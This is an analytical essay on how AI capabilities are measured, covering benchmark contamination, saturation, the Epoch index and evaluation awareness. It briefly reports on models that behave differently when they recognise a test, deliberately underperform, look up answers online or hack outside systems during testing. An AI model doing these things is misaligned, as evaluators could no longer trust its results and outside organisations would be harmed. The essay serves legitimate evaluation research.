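One remedy is for evaluations to claim less about what a high score shows. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects. It states that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions, which have definite answers that a computer can mark. This claim would still hold if a model got full marks but could not do other kinds of work, such as running a meeting.

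Testers can also check whether a test ranks systems in the same order as an outside measure. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Users did not always prefer the model with the higher ARC score. This is weak evidence against ARC, since voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a clever one, but it is a good reason not to choose an everyday assistant by its ARC score.

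### Skills in the order children acquire them

Turing's child machine and the AGI Preschool both start with the skills of small children, and the roadmap's reading curriculum and high school add skills that children learn later. Language models acquired these skills in a different order, and could discuss physics before they could reliably count blocks in a picture.

Testers therefore still need to ask easy questions after a model does something difficult. Humanity's Last Exam leaves them out by design. Phan and colleagues tried every question on leading models before accepting it, and rejected those that the models answered correctly. A high score on the remaining questions doesn't show whether a model makes mistakes that a schoolchild would not.

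METR's time horizons depend on the related assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This holds fairly well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance projects. Epoch AI avoids the assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses models' results to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

### Learning before the test instead of during it

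Nilsson wanted a machine that could be taught a job, and the preschool test, the tests on unfamiliar games and the universal intelligence measure all reward a system for learning during the test. Pretrained systems do most of their learning before the test, and their training data may include the test itself.

*MMLU*, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, has been public since 2020, and developers long used it as a standard test of a model's knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measures how much contamination inflates its scores. Changing the surface form of the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. In a separate experiment, models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions.

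The seven-point fall is much smaller than the share of memorised questions, presumably because models could have answered many of those questions anyway. But it matters a great deal near the top of the scale, where a model that drops from 90% to 83% makes 70% more mistakes.

Neither figure measures contamination accurately. A changed question can be harder than the original, which exaggerates the effect, and a model may still recognise it, which hides part of the effect. A better check is to compare scores on public questions with scores on equally difficult unpublished ones. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions for this purpose. If a model does much better on the public questions, it may have seen them in training.

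Fresh questions solve only part of the problem, because they still measure what a model knew beforehand. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test that also includes learning. A judge designs several days of computer work for either a machine or a skilled professional. For example, the judge might train the participant as a call-centre operator, then have the participant take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

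Ng's test comes closer to Nilsson's idea of an educable machine than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, which assess only finished work. However, judges would set different tasks, some much easier than others, so a single pass would mean little. Comparing two systems would require many judges, and each comparison would take several days of a professional's time.

### Cheating without special programs

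The proposers expected people to cheat by writing separate code for each task, as in the bundle of algorithms Legg and Hutter described or the roadmap's "big switch statement". The organisers of General Game Playing withheld the rules until the match to prevent this.

Developers of language models can raise a score without writing special code for the test or intending to cheat. A model that trains on millions of puzzles in ARC's style will do better on ARC, whatever the reason for the training. Ng points out that publishing a fixed set of questions leads teams to tune their models to it, at least indirectly. Banning special-purpose code would not prevent this. Changing a test's format from time to time, as ARC Prize did when it replaced puzzles with games, helps more.

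Models with a web browser can also look up the answers. According to a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer online, and it counted confirmed cases as wrong.

These precautions are sensible, but a list of blocked sites can't cover pages that nobody has noticed. The same Claude model both searched for cheating and marked the answers, so any blind spot it had could affect both. An evaluator from outside the company could repeat the search with a different model.

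### Human level as the top of the scale

Turing's game, the Winograd Schema Challenge, the Todai Robot project and the Atari scores all used human performance as the target. Systems later exceeded it, with Agent57 beating the human baseline in all 57 Atari games and ChatGPT outscoring the best human candidates for the University of Tokyo. A scale that ends at human level can't measure any improvement beyond it.

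Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, so Phan and colleagues built a test with a much higher ceiling. They collected questions from specialists in so many fields that no single person could answer most of them. They intended it to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark with such broad coverage.

In early 2025, the best model that Phan and colleagues tested on the full set scored 8%. By June the best score was around 21%, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025). A year later, the highest score that R&D World (2026) listed was 64.7%, for Claude Mythos Preview. The best score had risen by an average of about three points a month since early 2025, and at that pace the exam would be saturated before the end of 2027.

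Tools account for only some of the rise. In R&D World's comparison, web search and other tools raised Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7% and GPT-5.5's from 41.4% to 52.2%.

The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions also made the early scores look worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three out of ten attempts. It would usually fail a single attempt, so the question would usually stay in the exam, and the same model would have a three-in-ten chance of answering it correctly the next time. Luck can therefore explain the first few points of improvement on such an exam, but not a rise from 8% to 64.7%.

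Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted this way of choosing questions in 2012, and its cost is that testers always need another exam soon.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

If every benchmark saturates within a few years, no single benchmark can track progress for longer than that. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale to get around this. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

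*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different examinations. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores at once.

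This puts models on the same scale even if they took different sets of benchmarks. Suppose, for example, that every slope is 0.1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a harder one, so the harder one must be about 20 points more difficult. A new model that never took the easy benchmark scores 88% on the harder one, which puts it about 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty and therefore about 40 points above the old model.

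The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows the expected scores of five models on two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The first three rows are Epoch AI's example, and the last two apply the same formula to stronger models.

| Model's index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
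|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 175 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models very well around 145 and hardly at all above 170. WeirdML never separates them as sharply, but remains useful for longer.

The index delays saturation but does not prevent it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would not qualify until somebody wrote harder ones.

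It also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Since every slope is positive, a model with a higher index should do better on every benchmark. This is a reasonable approximation for language models. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the median correlation was higher for benchmarks from different categories (0.79) than for those from the same category (0.68). If mathematics and programming were largely separate abilities, correlations should be higher within a category. Epoch AI cautions, however, that it had few observations for each pair of benchmarks.

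The assumption that a single index can capture how systems compare fails when the comparison includes people. Most people can solve the original ARC puzzles but would do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single index can't show that the person is ahead on one benchmark and the model on the other.

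*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a further objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Similarly, a ten-point rise on the index has a definite meaning for expected scores on its benchmarks, but not as an amount of general ability. Concluding from a steeper line that AI progress has sped up is therefore risky, because another reasonable formula could stretch or compress parts of the scale.

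Epoch AI also acknowledges that it needs better ways to make sure scores are comparable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% or 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on how its memory worked. A statistical model can't detect such differences in test settings from the scores alone.

Other measures have no human ceiling. In the imitation games of Mitropolsky and colleagues, models compete against one another for a chess-style rating, so a better model makes the test harder for the rest. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, much as Mahoney proposed in 1999. It equals 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token, so a model that averages 3 bits is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested using perplexity to coordinate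 a slowdown in AI development. Such a plan would need to account for reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

### Recognising a test

Players in the Turing test know they are taking part in a test. None of the other seven proposals depended on whether the machine noticed that it was being tested, and a program like Deep Blue or Q-learning could not have noticed. Language models often can, and if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

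Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use. They showed each transcript to a model, asked it up to five questions about where the transcript came from, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The final result is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50%.

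The twelve models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. The choice of transcripts could explain a small part of these scores, because long tool-use sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts and only 24% of the tests. But a model that labelled every ordinary chat a test and every long tool-use session real would have scored only about 60%.

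Li and colleagues found another clue unrelated to testing, which is the writing style of the model that produced the transcript. Every model they asked judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Earlier studies mixed transcripts from many models without correcting for this, so their rankings may be wrong.

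Recognizing a test when asked directly is also easier than noticing one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, though the figures would be too low if a model hid what it knew. Some models do say on their own that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model can register that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models with public weights. For all six, the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary prompts better than chance. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it. Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide stronger evidence of use. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a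 test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it otherwise would because it is being watched, or worse because it treats the situation as unreal. It might also deliberately do worse on a test of ability.

Realistic tasks only partly disguise a test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts of GDPval's professional tasks. It almost never said that the purpose was to measure its performance, but when asked where the transcripts came from, it usually said a benchmark. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses only benchmark scores, so a model that deliberately underperformed on several benchmarks would appear less capable than it is.

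### Ability without conduct

All eight proposals score agents on results. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards regardless of how an agent gets them, so an agent that gets a reward by deceiving the person who gives it scores as well as one that does the task. The only clear exception among the roadmap's scenarios is the high school scenario, where Adams and colleagues wanted to know whether the machine helped or hindered its classmates.

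*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems each hacked other organisations' computers during testing in the summer of 2026. A test of hacking skill would count each break-in as a success, but an employer would want to know whether the system respects limits, which no ability score would measure.

Conduct is harder to test because a single serious failure can matter more than thousands of successes. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in 1,000. A test of 300 tasks would miss this about 74% of the time, yet the model would do it about 1,000 times in a million tasks. Testers can look for situations that provoke bad behaviour, but those may be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

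Ability scores can also depend on a model's conduct, such as whether it refuses questions. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in one run of Humanity's Last Exam, and on some tests another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts it refused. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top with this help, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the models separately. Users need to know the refusal rate as well as the score, because a refusal and a wrong answer have different consequences.

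Humanity's Last Exam does measure one aspect of conduct, whether a model indicates that it may be wrong. Phan and colleagues asked models for their confidence and compared it with their accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 15% of the time has an error of 75 percentage points. Every model they tested had a typical error above 70 points, so users could not have relied on the models' stated confidence to spot bad answers.

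Taylor argues for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Publishing the questions would cause the same problems it caused for MMLU and make the tests easier to recognise. Publishing the method and marking rules while keeping the questions private would give the public much of what Taylor wants.

### The ideas that held

Adams and colleagues were right to ask for breadth because, as Dhar and colleagues note, averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √*n*. With 25 tasks, the error is about a fifth of what it is with one. This works only if the testers choose tasks at random from those that matter. In practice they tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and adding more of these does not correct the bias.

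Novelty and secrecy have also proved useful, most clearly when models with similar scores on the ARC puzzles scored very differently on the new games. Secrecy has become harder to maintain because a tester has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 on its private questions under a rule that let Anthropic retain them. ARC Prize kept its questions for later models, but users of Claude Fable 5 lost an independent result.

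The case for interaction is stronger than the record of the human Turing test suggests. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told the judges to ignore style and ask questions of substance, the relations between most models remained stable. Interrogators may therefore focus on slang and small talk because of their instructions, which an organiser can change.

Nilsson's preference for testing machines on work that somebody wants done has an advantage over all the artificial tasks. A model trained specifically for bookkeeping or call-centre work is useful even if it is less general than its score suggests, whereas a model trained specifically for pronoun questions may be useless for anything else.

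### What to measure next

Researchers who accept most of these lessons still disagree about the purpose of evaluation. Dhar and colleagues want to measure generality, which they define as a system's average performance over the whole range of tasks it may face, instead of intelligence. They reject the common assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent that range and that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the scores. In one of their examples, an engineer builds a robot for handball and badminton, then finds that it cannot play polo.

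Their definition has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's formula, because somebody has to decide how much each task counts. They also suggest a second measure of generality, the reciprocal of the spread of a system's successes along a scale of difficulty. It rewards systems that succeed at everything up to a certain difficulty and fail beyond it. But on their formula, a system that can do every task up to difficulty 1 scores 3.5, while one that can do every task up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11. The measure detects gaps in a system's abilities, but it is misleading unless testers also report the highest difficulty the system can handle.

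They are also too quick to dismiss hidden traits. The capability in Epoch AI's index is a hidden trait in the statistical sense, and it lets people predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken. Such a number can be useful whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the model.

*The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026 by Hernández-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, questions whether generality is the right goal. According to CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, they propose three standpoints. Diversity means judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of ranking every system on one scale. Partnership means asking whether people who work with a system become more capable or lose their skills. Systemicity means considering the effects on society as a whole.

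A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records has little use for a score that includes chess and music, so there is a strong case for judging a system's suitability for a particular job. The effects on people are harder to measure. It may take years to find out whether doctors who rely on a system lose skills, and by then the developer will have replaced it several times. Such studies are still worth doing, because no test of a model on its own could reveal the problem, but they can't replace tests that can be finished before release.

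Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on what current tests leave out. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their project CRUX, AI agents carried out research and wrote papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. METR's findings are similar. In one of its tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

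There is good evidence for a gap, but less for the claim that it is growing. The Remote Labor Index also depends on human judgment, and its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year. But freelance projects come with a client's instructions, while a researcher has to decide what is worth doing, so models may improve quickly at freelance work and slowly at research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models. To show whether the gap is growing, they would need to keep the tasks and the reviewers' standards the same, and not tell the reviewers which model wrote each paper.
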